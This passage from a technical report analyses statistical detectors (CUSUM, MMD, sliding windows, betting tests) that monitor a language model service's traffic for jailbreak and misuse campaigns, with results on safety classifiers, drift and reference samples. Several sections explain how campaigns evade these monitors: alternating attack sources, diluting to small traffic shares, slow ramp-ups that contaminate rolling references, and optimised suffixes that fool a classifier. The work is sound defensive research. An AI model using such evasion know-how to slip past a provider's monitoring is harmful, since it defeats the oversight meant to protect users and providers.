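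Persist-3 handles such mixtures badly because a single known source has to fit all ten prompts in its window. It raised a false alarm on 2.7% of streams when the researchers switched between known sources every 40 prompts, and on 61% when they switched every 5. On a large service, consecutive flagged prompts would usually come from different people using different methods, so the provider would have to separate the stream by account or group first.

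Attackers could also mix methods on purpose. When prompts from a new source alternated with prompts from known sources in runs of 12, Persist-3 raised an alarm during 45% of the new source's runs. With runs of three, it raised an alarm during only 8%, although 61% of streams still had an alarm during at least one of the new source's runs. The researchers did not test an attacker who watches the detector and adapts to it.

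The first filter can also keep new attacks from reaching the detector. These are the attacks that Persist-3 should find, but they are also the ones that a filter trained on older attacks is most likely to miss, and prompts it misses never reach the detector.

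## The trade-off between speed and false alarms

A detector with a lower threshold catches a change sooner but raises more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated stream whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too small a change to see on a plot. A CUSUM detector with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

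Statisticians have worked out the shortest detection delay possible for a given rate of false alarms. Making false alarms ten times rarer usually adds little delay, but halving the signal's strength adds a lot.

### Measuring false alarms and delay

The average run length is the expected number of prompts until the first alarm when the traffic never changes. Its inverse is the false alarm rate per prompt. On a service with 100 million prompts a day, an average run length of one billion prompts means one false alarm every ten days on average. A CUSUM's false alarms come at nearly random times, so the chance of one on any given day, including the first, is about 10%.

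Papers report false alarm rates in different units, which can make a detector look far better or worse than it is. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* uses replies about 120 tokens long. Limiting false alarms to 1% of those replies requires a rate of about one in 10,000 per token, roughly a hundred times stricter than 1% per token. The MMD detector flagged 0.3% of benign windows of 1,500 prompts each, which corresponds to an average run length of 500,000 prompts.

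Detection delay is harder to define because it depends on when the change comes and what the scores were like before it. A CUSUM total may be at zero when a campaign starts, or it may already be halfway to the threshold by chance. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proposed taking the worst case of both:

worst-case delay = max over ν and x₁, …, x_ν of E[(T − ν)⁺ | x₁, …, x_ν]

ν is the index of the last prompt before the change, x₁ to x_ν are the scores up to then, and the plus sign means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay. For each possible ν and history of scores, the formula averages the delay over the scores that could follow, then takes the largest average. A CUSUM's worst history is one that leaves its total at zero, because a higher total is already closer to the alarm threshold.

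*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) also describes a milder measure by Moshe Pollak, which averages over the possible histories instead of taking the worst one. Both measures consider every starting point, which matters because a detector's delay can depend on when the shift begins. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) reports on a detector that accumulates evidence by betting on how each new score ranks against a fixed reference sample. Its median delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 benign samples. A test in which the attack begins almost immediately would make such a detector look much faster than it would be after a month without attacks.

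### The limit on detection delay

How quickly a detector can respond depends on how much evidence each prompt supplies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures this evidence as the average of log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)] over prompts from after the change. CUSUM adds this logarithm to its total at every prompt, so during an attack the total rises by an average of D per prompt. D is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For normally distributed scores whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, D equals δ²/2, so a shift of 1 supplies 0.5 nats per prompt and a shift of 0.1 supplies 0.005.

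Lorden proved that, for large average run lengths, no detector can have a shorter worst-case delay than approximately

delay ≈ log(average run length) / D

He also showed that CUSUM achieves this, and *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) presents the argument. A CUSUM threshold of log γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ. After the change, the total rises by D per prompt, so it reaches the threshold in about log γ / D prompts. George Moustakides proved the stronger result in the previous section in 1986, which holds for every average run length and not just for large ones.

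*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the average run length grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Making false alarms much rarer therefore adds little delay. By Lorden's formula, increasing the average run length from one billion to ten billion lengthens the delay by only about 11%, because the natural logarithm of the run length rises from 20.7 to 23.0. With a divergence of 0.5 nats, the delay rises from 41 prompts to 46. At a run length of one billion, halving the divergence to 0.25 nats doubles the delay from 41 prompts to 83.

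The 11% is too low for weak signals, because Lorden's formula is a limit that they approach slowly. A more precise approximation by David Siegmund gives 38 and 43 prompts for a shift of 1, close to the figures above. For a shift of 0.01 and an average run length of one billion, Lorden's formula gives 414,000 prompts and Siegmund's gives 196,000. A tenfold longer run length adds about 2.3/D prompts under both formulas. For this weak shift that is 46,000 prompts, or 23% of Siegmund's figure.

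#### When the approximation holds

Lorden's result assumes that prompts are independent, that they all follow one distribution before the change and another after it, and that both distributions are known. The divergence must also be positive and finite. It would be infinite if campaign prompts contained something that never appears in ordinary traffic, but then a single prompt containing it would be enough to detect the campaign.

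Some of these conditions can be relaxed. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, Tze Leung Lai extended the lower bound to dependent data in 1998, provided that, among other conditions, the average evidence per observation settles to a steady value. Lorden showed that, for a large family of distributions that includes the normal, a CUSUM that estimates the size of the shift from the data has the same limiting delay as one given the size in advance.

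A CUSUM takes longer to detect a campaign when it is set for the wrong size of shift. Suppose a provider sets one for a shift of 1 and an average run length of one billion prompts between false alarms, but the campaign raises scores by only 0.5. By Siegmund's formula, the alarm takes about 400 prompts, compared with about 140 for a CUSUM set for a shift of 0.5 with the same average run length.

The score can also lose much of the divergence in the data. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* measured this loss on human-labelled replies, using 33 features such as text statistics and the probabilities the model gave to its own words. The features had a divergence of about 3.5 nats per token, so the shortest possible delay at an average run length of 100 tokens was about 1.3 tokens. The main detector caught only 24% of the hallucinations, and took 11.5 tokens to catch those. It reduced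 the features to one learned score that provided only 0.78 nats of evidence per token, which by itself raises the expected delay to 5.9 tokens. The study attributes the remaining factor of two to strong correlation between consecutive scores, which the formula doesn't handle well over such short delays.

Rescaling the score changed nothing, and a more flexible recalibration recovered only 12% of the rate. The same problem would affect a provider that reduces activations to a probe score. If the score keeps half of the divergence between campaign and benign traffic, the detector needs about twice as many prompts to detect the campaign, and lowering the threshold to speed up detection would cause more false alarms.

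### Setting an alarm budget

In practice, analysts' time limits how many false alarms a service can tolerate. On the fictitious service, the MMD detector would raise about 200 false alarms a day. If each takes half an hour to dismiss, that is 100 hours of work a day, enough to occupy 12 to 13 people full time. If one real campaign a week sets off one alarm, only about one alarm in 1,400 is genuine, and analysts will find it hard to take each one seriously.

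If the team can handle one false alarm a day, the average run length has to rise from 500,000 prompts to 100 million, and its logarithm from 13.1 to 18.4. A CUSUM would therefore raise 99.5% fewer false alarms with roughly 40% more delay, and one alarm in eight would be genuine.

The false-alarm budget has to cover every detector the provider runs. Five detectors on the same traffic would each need an average run length of 500 million prompts, which adds about 9% to the detection delay. Dividing the service into 1,000 equal streams doesn't make the requirement stricter, since each stream takes 1,000 days to reach 100 million prompts.

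At the peak of Alibaba's operation, each hour of delay in detection would have let through about 125,000 more exchanges, and a provider cannot take back answers it has already given. One compromise is to use two thresholds. Crossing the lower one could start an automatic check, such as having a language model read the most unusual prompts, and crossing the higher one could alert an analyst. If the lower threshold gave a false alarm every 500,000 prompts on average and the higher one every 100 million, the automatic check would start about 29% sooner than the analyst's review.

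### Short windows, long windows and running totals

The best window length and the best CUSUM setting both depend on the strength of the attack. The table shows the average number of prompts between the change and the alarm for six detectors, all with an average run length of 100 million prompts. Benign scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The change raises the average score by 1, 0.1 or 0.01, which corresponds to attack shares of 50%, 5% or 0.5% if attack prompts score 2 on average. The window figures assume that the change happens at the start of a window, and the CUSUM figures use Siegmund's formula.

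| Detector | Average rises by 1 | Rises by 0.1 | Rises by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows of 100 prompts | 100 | 1.1 million | 61 million |
| Windows of 10,000 prompts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.1 million |
| Windows of 1 million prompts | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| CUSUM set for a shift of 1 | 34 | 4.5 million | 73 million |
| CUSUM set for a shift of 0.1 | 140 | 2,400 | 11 million |
| CUSUM set for a shift of 0.01 | 860 | 8,900 | 150,000 |

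Windows of 100 prompts detect the strong attack quickly but are almost useless against the weak one, because detecting it takes more than half as long as raising a false alarm. Windows of a million prompts detect all three attacks, but detecting any of them takes at least about 14 minutes of traffic.

In each column, the CUSUM set for the actual shift is the fastest, but a well-chosen window comes close. For the middle column, windows of 2,500 prompts would take about 3,000 prompts, compared with CUSUM's 2,400. CUSUM's bigger advantage is that it still works well when the attack is stronger than expected. Set for a shift of 0.01, it catches a shift of 1 within 860 prompts, while a window long enough to catch a shift of 0.01 takes a million. CUSUM doesn't work as well when the attack is weaker than expected, so a provider that can run only one should set it for the weakest campaign it wants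 to catch.

Running all three CUSUMs is better still. If each had an average run length of 300 million prompts, together they would produce about one false alarm a day. The delays would be about 36, 2,600 and 170,000 prompts, each at most 15% longer than the best single detector's delay in the same column.

Judging one observation at a time gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, according to a proof by Pollak and Krieger that Xie and colleagues cite. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that CUSUM has a shorter average delay than Shiryaev–Roberts when the change comes early, and a longer one when it comes late. A provider that monitors traffic for months would more often face a late change.

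### A test on four safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured these trade-offs on safety classifiers, separate models that read a prompt and return the probability that it is unsafe. The main detector tracks these probabilities rather than activations. Leong simulated the traffic from public datasets and machine-written prompts. After finding errors in the detector code, Leong re-ran the main experiment in October 2026, and the results barely changed.

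Two of the classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small, with 86 million parameters each. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with 8 and 9 billion. Every stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five sets:

- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased
- harmful prompts in Singlish, the mixed English of Singapore
- harmful text placed inside long, harmless documents
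- real jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with a suffix that an automated search had optimised to fool DeBERTa

Leong combined the four classifiers and five sets with 20 random seeds and two window lengths, for 800 runs. In each run, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. The threshold was the 97th percentile of the highest values reached on 50 benign streams.

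A run counted as a validated detection if the alarm came after the switch and a matching benign stream raised none. Of the 800 runs, 694 (86.8%) met this standard. The other 106 failed because of a false alarm before the switch, on the benign stream, or both. Every stream with a switch raised an alarm. In the validated runs, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts with windows of 100 prompts and 45.6 with windows of 200. The table gives the mean delay for each combination, averaged over both window lengths.

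| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long documents | Jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The same harmful content can take three times as long to detect with one classifier as with another, so a delay measured with one classifier does little to predict the delay with another. Some columns also don't measure what their labels describe. Leong's software cut the long documents to their first 1,000 characters, which contained no harmful text in 200 of the 300 documents. Some of the texts labeled as paraphrases were GPT-4o's refusals to write one.

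These streams are far easier to detect than a diluted campaign because they switch from entirely harmless prompts to almost all harmful ones. Even so, with a 100-prompt window, the window held about 40 prompts from after the switch by the time of the average alarm. A campaign that made up 5% of traffic would contribute only about five prompts to the window.

The detector also raised far too many false alarms for a large service. Between 2.0% and 9.5% of benign streams of only 500 prompts set off an alarm, depending on the classifier. At the overall rate of 5.6%, a service with 100 million prompts a day would get about 11,000 false alarms daily. Leong warns that the benign streams overlapped with the data used to set the threshold, so these rates are not an independent estimate.

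A smaller experiment used only the 22 suffix attacks that had made DeBERTa score a harmful prompt as safe. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the prompts now scored much like benign ones. Llama Guard, which the attacks were not designed to fool, gave the same prompts higher scores, and its monitor detected the change in 14 of 40 runs. A successful attack on a classifier can therefore remove nearly all the divergence from that classifier's score.

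#### Comparing score tests, MMD and betting

Leong ran MMD on vectors from just before each classifier's output, so these are the classifier's activations, not those of the model that answers the user. In 120 runs covering all four classifiers and three of the prompt sets, MMD detected every shift in the first window checked. But that window began exactly at the switch and contained only shifted prompts, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was run on a mixture of old and new prompts, so the delays are not comparable. For each classifier, MMD raised false alarms on zero to three of the 30 benign windows.

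The betting test resembles the e-detectors described earlier, but it starts with a single stake and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It also detected all 120 shifts and raised no false alarms on 40 benign streams, although with so few streams the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 9%. An earlier version of the study reported that it outperformed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test when harmful prompts made up a smaller share of the traffic. Leong has withdrawn that finding because the betting test had a reference sample of 500 scores and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had only 100.

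The difference came entirely from the size of the reference sample. In streams where the harmful share rose to 30%, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected 4 of 10 shifts with the smaller sample and all 10 with the larger one. With the larger sample, its mean delay was 72 prompts, compared with 123 for the betting test. At a share of 100%, the mean delays were 45 and 54 prompts, respectively. This comparison covered only DeBERTa and the paraphrases, and 30% is still a very large share for a campaign.

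Leong tested lower shares in a simulation with artificial scores based on DeBERTa's. The simulation included both CUSUM and an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which gives recent scores more weight than old ones. The target was a false alarm on 5% of benign streams, each 5,000 prompts long.

| Detector | Smallest share detected in at least 80% of streams | Delay at that share | Delay at a 12% share |
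|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, 100-prompt window | 20% | 365 | 1,421 |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 | 88 |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 | 97 |

The running totals did much better, as theory predicts for weak, lasting changes. At a 12% share, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test missed 45% of the attacks, while CUSUM caught them all. The lowest share tested was 4%, so CUSUM may detect smaller ones. But Alibaba's operation would have stayed below 4% on the fictitious service, even at its peak.

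According to Lorden's formula, reducing false alarms from the simulation's rate to one per 100 million prompts would lengthen CUSUM's delay at a 4% share by about 60%, to about 1,500 prompts. The whole service receives that many in under two seconds. The estimate assumes that benign scores keep the distribution used to set the threshold, and another of Leong's experiments shows how much this assumption matters.

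In that experiment, Leong set the threshold on harmless prompts from a single dataset, then tested it on a mixture that also included general chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% of benign streams. Creative writing was the main cause. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe. Leong removed those, but the rest still had a different distribution of scores. When Leong set the threshold on the mixture instead, the rate fell to 2.6%.

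Two runs of this experiment gave very different results for CUSUM. In one, the false alarm rate rose only from 6.1% to 6.6% of streams, while in the other it rose to almost 100%. Leong did not find out why and does not claim that CUSUM is robust to mixed traffic. CUSUM did best against weak attacks in simulation, but it has not yet been shown to stay within an alarm budget on varied benign prompts.

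## When ordinary traffic changes too

In the previous section, a CUSUM set for a shift of 0.01 standard deviations took about 150,000 prompts to detect one, which a service with 100 million prompts a day receives in about two minutes. A shift of the same size caused by students returning to school would set off the alarm just as quickly. Benign traffic changes all the time, which is the main obstacle to using a pooled detector on a real service.

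In the running example, a benign shift of 0.01 is five times the campaign's effect of 0.002, and a test for any difference at all would raise an alarm almost every day. If the benign average drifts by that much from one day to the next, its total variation is

√(0.01² + 1/N)

The drift term (0.01²) and the chance term (1/N) are equal at 10,000 prompts. Beyond that, more data hardly helps. With 100 million prompts, the square root of their sum is still about 0.01, and a campaign would have to make up 1.5% of traffic to move the average by three times that. Without drift, 0.015% would be enough.

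A flag count is less affected by a small rise in every score, but other harmless changes can raise it much as an attack does. For example, a new online chemistry course could bring in a few thousand students whose prompts all score high.

### How ordinary traffic changes

Some of the variation depends on the time of day, the day of the week and the date. Anthropic (2026) reported in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of studies of Claude usage, that personal conversations make up around 35% of the total on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they fell sharply on the 16th.

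If the share of one kind of prompt rises by Δ and the share of another falls by the same amount, MMD² equals Δ² times the MMD² between the two kinds. Suppose two prompts of the same kind have an average similarity of 0.325, and a personal prompt and a work prompt have an average similarity of 0.3. The MMD² between the kinds is then 0.05, and a 15-point rise in the share of personal prompts at the weekend produces an MMD² of 0.0011. A campaign of identical prompts would need to make up about 4% of traffic to produce the same MMD².

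The amount of change also differs between devices. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025. Over that period, 20 different combinations of topic and purpose entered the monthly top ten on desktop computers, compared with 11 on phones. Creating art was near the top on desktop for two months and then dropped out of the top ten, possibly because a public craze for image generation had passed. A detector that uses one reference sample for both devices would also react when the share of traffic from each device changes.

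School terms and new customers can change traffic at the same time. *Learning curves*, the March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the drop was 12 percentage points in countries where students were on a break and 5 points where term was in session, so holidays explain only part of it. Anthropic also points to a rise in sign-ups that brought in more casual users.

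New users may change ordinary traffic more than shifts in existing users' habits do. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individuals' use, and the difference came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. Campaigns also operate through new accounts, so if a provider adjusts its detector to expect unusual traffic from new accounts, the detector may miss part of a campaign.

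The same study found that huge spikes in the later months of WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, came from large numbers of prompts with identical templates for tasks such as translation. This is the kind of templated traffic that earlier sections warned about.

### How far real prompts move

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (ACL 2026), Seegmiller and Preum measured natural drift directly in activations. They used the opening prompts of 479,000 real English conversations from WildChat. For each of three open models, they averaged the final layer's activations over each prompt's tokens.

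They made 192 comparisons, each between two samples of 1,000 prompts. For 64 of them, they divided the prompts, which date from April 2023 to May 2024, into 12 consecutive periods with equal numbers of prompts, and compared prompts from one period with prompts from earlier ones. Another 56 compared groups of users, defined by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. The remaining 72 compared prompts from nine places, including California, Moscow and Tokyo.

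Two of the study's four measures, MAUVE and the Δ-score, use activations. MAUVE sorts the activation vectors into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two samples. It is 1 when the distributions are identical and close to 0 when they hardly overlap. The Δ-score is the probability that a random new prompt is at least as typical of the old sample as a random old prompt, so 0.5 means no shift. BLEU instead measures the words and phrases that the samples share.

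| Comparison | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| User groups | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Places | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

MAUVE typically varied by 0.01 between pairs of random samples, so a drop to 0.54 clearly exceeds sampling variation, even with 1,000 prompts. The shift grew with the time between the samples. The fourth measure, perplexity, measures how poorly a model trained on the old prompts predicts the new ones. It barely separated natural drift from random sampling, and by this measure user groups differed less than random samples did.

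The figure for places probably exaggerates the effect of geography. Both printed examples from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed" story, which suggests that a few prolific users dominate some of the samples. One example from Paris is in French, although the researchers meant to keep only English prompts. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users most resemble Copilot's most active users, so drift on a commercial service could be larger or smaller than these figures.

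### A jailbreak detector that retrains itself

Attacks also change over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly this makes a detector obsolete, using timestamped prompts from February to December 2023. Their detector, a fine-tuned language model with 3 billion parameters, classifies the text of one prompt at a time instead of pooling traffic. Updating it without trusted labels poses the same problem, though.

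The 19,650 benign prompts are real prompts from WildChat. About 900 jailbreaks come from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. The other 3,000 are simulated. The researchers drew ten a day from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked, and favoured templates that were popular or rising fast. They added a harmful request to almost every jailbreak.

A detector trained only on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A self-trained detector labelled the new prompts each week and was then retrained on all the data so far, as if its labels were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the self-trained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the fixed one. Retraining with correct human labels for every prompt also gave 99.7%.

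Self-training didn't always work this well. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught with a false positive rate of 1% of benign prompts.

| Detector and initial labelled data | Never retrained | Retrained weekly on its own labels | Retrained weekly on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, one month | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Full model, one week | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama (a smaller model), one month | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
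| Classification head on a frozen model, one month | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

The last row is the closest to a probe, because retraining changes only a small classifier, not the model that supplies its input. This classifier was the best detector in the table when retrained on human labels, but retraining on its own labels made it slightly worse than no retraining. The researchers ran these variants only once, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance. Still, good results from self-training a full model are weak evidence that self-training a probe would work.

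To reduce the work of retraining, the researchers also tried retraining the full model on only the half of the data it was least certain about. But it then caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, about the same as the fixed detector. Keeping all the data, however, makes the training set grow for as long as the service runs.

#### A separate monitor for new jailbreaks

Self-training depends on slow change, because a detector that mislabels a completely new attack will then train on the wrong label. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that needs no training. For each prompt that led to a harmful reply, a language model separates the harmful request from the text around it, and the system replaces that request with each of ten others from different categories of harm. It then sends the new prompts to a small model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the surrounding text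 is probably a general-purpose jailbreak.

At a false positive rate of 1%, this monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, fewer than the self-trained detector. But it did much better than that detector on two automated attacks that were absent from the dataset, AutoDAN and GCG. Among the prompts that produced harmful replies, it caught 51% of those from AutoDAN, compared with the self-trained detector's 10%, and 79% of those from GCG, compared with 14%.

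These results assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. The simulated jailbreaks also reuse the same 76 templates, and the templates' popularity changes gradually, which suits self-training. The equivalent for a pooled detector would be to expand the reference sample with every window that raises no alarm. That is riskier, because a single missed window can add thousands of prompts from a campaign to the sample.

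### Adjusting for expected changes

The simplest remedy is to compare similar traffic, such as a Tuesday morning with earlier Tuesday mornings, or business customers with other business customers. The provider can also reweight a general reference sample to match the current mix of prompts. Suppose personal prompts score 0.1 higher on average than others. When their share rises from 35% to 50% at the weekend, the overall average rises by 0.015, more than seven times the campaign's effect. To remove this difference, the provider counts each personal prompt in the reference 1.43 times (50/35) and every other prompt 0.77 times (50/65).

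Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, developed a more general version of this idea. Each data point comes with a context, such as the time of day, and only differences that the context can't explain count as drift. Their test estimates the MMD between new and reference data at each context, then averages over the contexts in the new data. To set the threshold, the test randomly reassigns each point to the new or the reference sample, with a probability that depends on the point's context. Ordinary shuffling would break the link between context and sample.

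*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023), by the same authors, argues that even a powerful, well-calibrated detector can be of little use unless its operator can specify which changes to allow. But an operator who allows too much can miss attacks. One context the authors suggested in 2022 is the share of each known subgroup. On a language model service, allowing these shares to change would stop alarms about a rise in data-analysis prompts, including a rise caused by a campaign whose prompts resemble ordinary data analysis. Thousands of copies of one template would still show up, because they change the distribution within the subgroup.

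Matching also requires past data for every context. A new product or country has none, and rare combinations of language, hour and customer type have little. Even a huge service has few comparable periods. A year of traffic includes only 52 Tuesdays, which is too few to measure how large a deviation occurs on one normal Tuesday in a thousand. Tax deadlines and exam seasons may come only once a year.

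A second remedy is to predict the average score from the hour, weekday, holidays and recent trend, then run the detector on the difference between the actual and predicted scores. This needs less data than a separate reference for every context, but the predictions have to be extremely accurate. If they explain 90% of the variance in the running example, the typical daily deviation falls from 0.01 to 0.0032, which is still larger than the campaign's effect of 0.002. They would have to explain 99.6% for the campaign's effect to be three times the typical deviation.

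The provider can't predict sudden news stories from a calendar, but it could correct for them by subtracting the change in long-standing customers' traffic from the change in new customers' traffic, since the news affects both. This works only if both groups respond to the news in the same way, and a wave of new customers with different interests would still look like an attack.

### Rolling and frozen references

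A rolling reference follows changes that nobody predicted. Suppose the provider compares each day's average score with the average of the previous 30 days. A campaign starts small and its attack share grows by 0.01 percentage points a day, which raises the average score by 0.0002 a day. A harmless trend raises it by another 0.0005 a day. The table shows how much the campaign and the trend each contribute to the gap between the day's traffic and the reference.

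| Day | Attack share | Campaign's part, rolling reference | Campaign's part, frozen reference | Harmless trend's part, frozen reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3% | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| 300 | 3% | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.150 |

The attack share in the rolling reference rises at the same rate as in the traffic, about half a month behind. By day 300 the campaign is sending 3 million prompts a day, about as many as Alibaba's operation at its peak, but it adds only 0.003 to the gap, less than a third of the normal daily variation. As in the contaminated-reference experiment, the detector responds only to the difference between these two shares.

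A frozen reference keeps the evidence of the campaign but becomes outdated. After 60 days, the harmless trend alone has moved the average by 0.03, three times the normal daily variation. The detector then raises false alarms, every few days at first and eventually every day. By day 300 the total gap is 0.21. The campaign caused 0.06 of it, but that share can't be determined from the total alone.

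Delaying the update does not solve this. If prompts enter the rolling reference only after 30 days, both parts of the gap roughly triple, the campaign's to 0.009 and the harmless trend's from 0.008 to 0.023. The delay does give the provider time to investigate. If it bans an account during those 30 days, it can keep that account's prompts out of the reference.

A provider can use both kinds of reference. It uses the rolling one for daily alarms about sudden changes. Every month or so, analysts compare the rolling reference with a frozen sample they trust and try to explain the differences. This takes skill, because most of the differences will come from new products, new customers and new habits.

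The frozen sample also has to be largely free of attacks. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen prompts and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of the sample. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they need to find none in 3,000. But reviewers would miss the data-analyst prompt, because it looks harmless on its own. Taking the sample from verified, long-standing customers reduces the risk of including such prompts, but the sample then represents new customers poorly.

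### Ignoring small shifts

The detector can also ignore every shift below a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01 in the running example, it raises an alarm only when the day's average differs from the reference by more than 0.01 plus a margin for chance variation. At 100 million prompts a day, that margin is about 0.0003, so the threshold is about 0.0103.

This stops the daily alarms about ordinary drift, but a campaign below about 0.5% of traffic can no longer raise an alarm by itself. If the benign average is 0.01 below its usual level on a given day, the campaign can grow to about 1% of traffic, or a million prompts a day, before it triggers an alarm. Cobb and Van Looveren describe lowering sensitivity as a common response to harmless changes and warn that it also makes harmful ones harder to detect.

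The sequential detectors can include a tolerance too. In a CUSUM, the provider sets the allowance k, the amount subtracted from each score, above 0.01, so the running total still tends to fall on a day when the benign average has risen by 0.01. The e-detector described earlier has a built-in tolerance because it assumes only that the average benign score stays at or below a limit.

For MMD, the provider can allow for natural drift by setting the threshold from pairs of past benign windows on different days instead of from shuffled labels. The provider then doesn't have to guess how much drift to allow. If some pairs compare a weekday with a weekend, however, the threshold has to exceed the 0.0011 calculated above, and a campaign of identical prompts could reach an attack share of about 4% without triggering an alarm.

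A tolerance also has to cover the traffic the service will receive. Leong's false alarm rate rose more than fivefold when the benign prompts came from a more varied mixture than the one used to set the threshold.

### New models need new references

An update to the model changes the activations even if users send the same prompts. The model computes activations by combining each token's numbers with its own weights, and training changes those weights. If an update rotated a two-dimensional activation space by 90 degrees, a prompt at (2, 0) would move to (0, 2). The distances between prompts would stay the same, but distances to a reference sample from the old model would be meaningless, and the detector would raise an alarm on ordinary traffic. Real updates also change the distances between prompts.

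Measured drift can depend on the choice of model. In Seegmiller and Preum's comparisons over time, the same prompts gave an average Δ-score of 0.50 with Llama 3 8B, which suggests almost no drift, but 0.42 and 0.40 with two sizes of Qwen2.5. MAUVE varied much less, from 0.51 to 0.55. A provider therefore can't assume that an old threshold will suit a new model, even with the same measure. A new system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message, can also require a new reference, because the activations of later tokens depend on it.

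The provider has to run its reference prompts through the updated model, then recalculate the mean, covariance, PCA directions and thresholds, and retrain any probe. Reprocessing a million prompts takes about 1% of the computation that the fictitious service uses to read prompts each day.

The provider needs the original text because it can't convert stored vectors, means or covariances exactly into those of the new model. Deleting the text and keeping only summary statistics protects users' privacy, but it leaves the provider without a usable reference after the next model update. If the provider deletes prompts after 30 days, it can rebuild references for only the last 30 days, so it loses the matched references for last year's exam season.

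The provider can store less in several ways. Before release, it can run the new model in the background on a small share of live traffic and build a reference from the results, although this covers only recent weeks. For long-term comparisons, it can keep sentence embeddings from a separate, unchanged model. It can also keep a permanent sample from users who agree to it, but they may not be typical. WildChat's users, who agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, were unusually heavy users.

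Recomputing the reference doesn't account for changes in what people ask the new model to do. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that programming made up a 52% smaller share of participants' conversations with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, while the share of role-play was 186% larger. Part of that difference may be due to the passage of time rather than the model. Either way, prompts written for the old model are a poor guide to normal traffic on the new one. The provider has to collect new reference traffic after the release, and that traffic will include any campaign that starts on release day.

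## Slow and low-volume attacks

Small campaigns would be hard to detect even if a provider's reference sample contained no attacks and never went out of date. Ordinary prompts dilute a campaign's signal, and a tenfold dilution can make detection up to a hundred times slower. A slow attacker therefore gets more requests through before the alarm than a fast one, but needs much longer to send them.

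### How dilution weakens the signal

If benign prompts follow a distribution P and attack prompts follow a distribution A, traffic with an attack share of ρ follows the mixture

Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρA

A kernel in effect places every prompt at a point in a larger space, and MMD is the distance between the average points of two distributions. The average point for Q lies on the straight line from P's average to A's, a fraction ρ of the way along, so

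MMD(Q, P) = ρ × MMD(A, P)

This is why MMD² depended on the square of the attack share in the data-analyst example. A window containing only that campaign would have an MMD² of 1 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.7. Multiplying this by the square of the attack share, 0.05², gives the earlier figure of 0.00175.

The chance variation of MMD² is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so the window has to grow as 1/ρ² to keep the signal equally clear. The table shows the window size at which this campaign's MMD² is about six standard deviations above zero, with a reference sample of the same size.

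| Attack share | MMD² | Prompts in the window | Attack prompts among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00175 | 1,500 | 75 |
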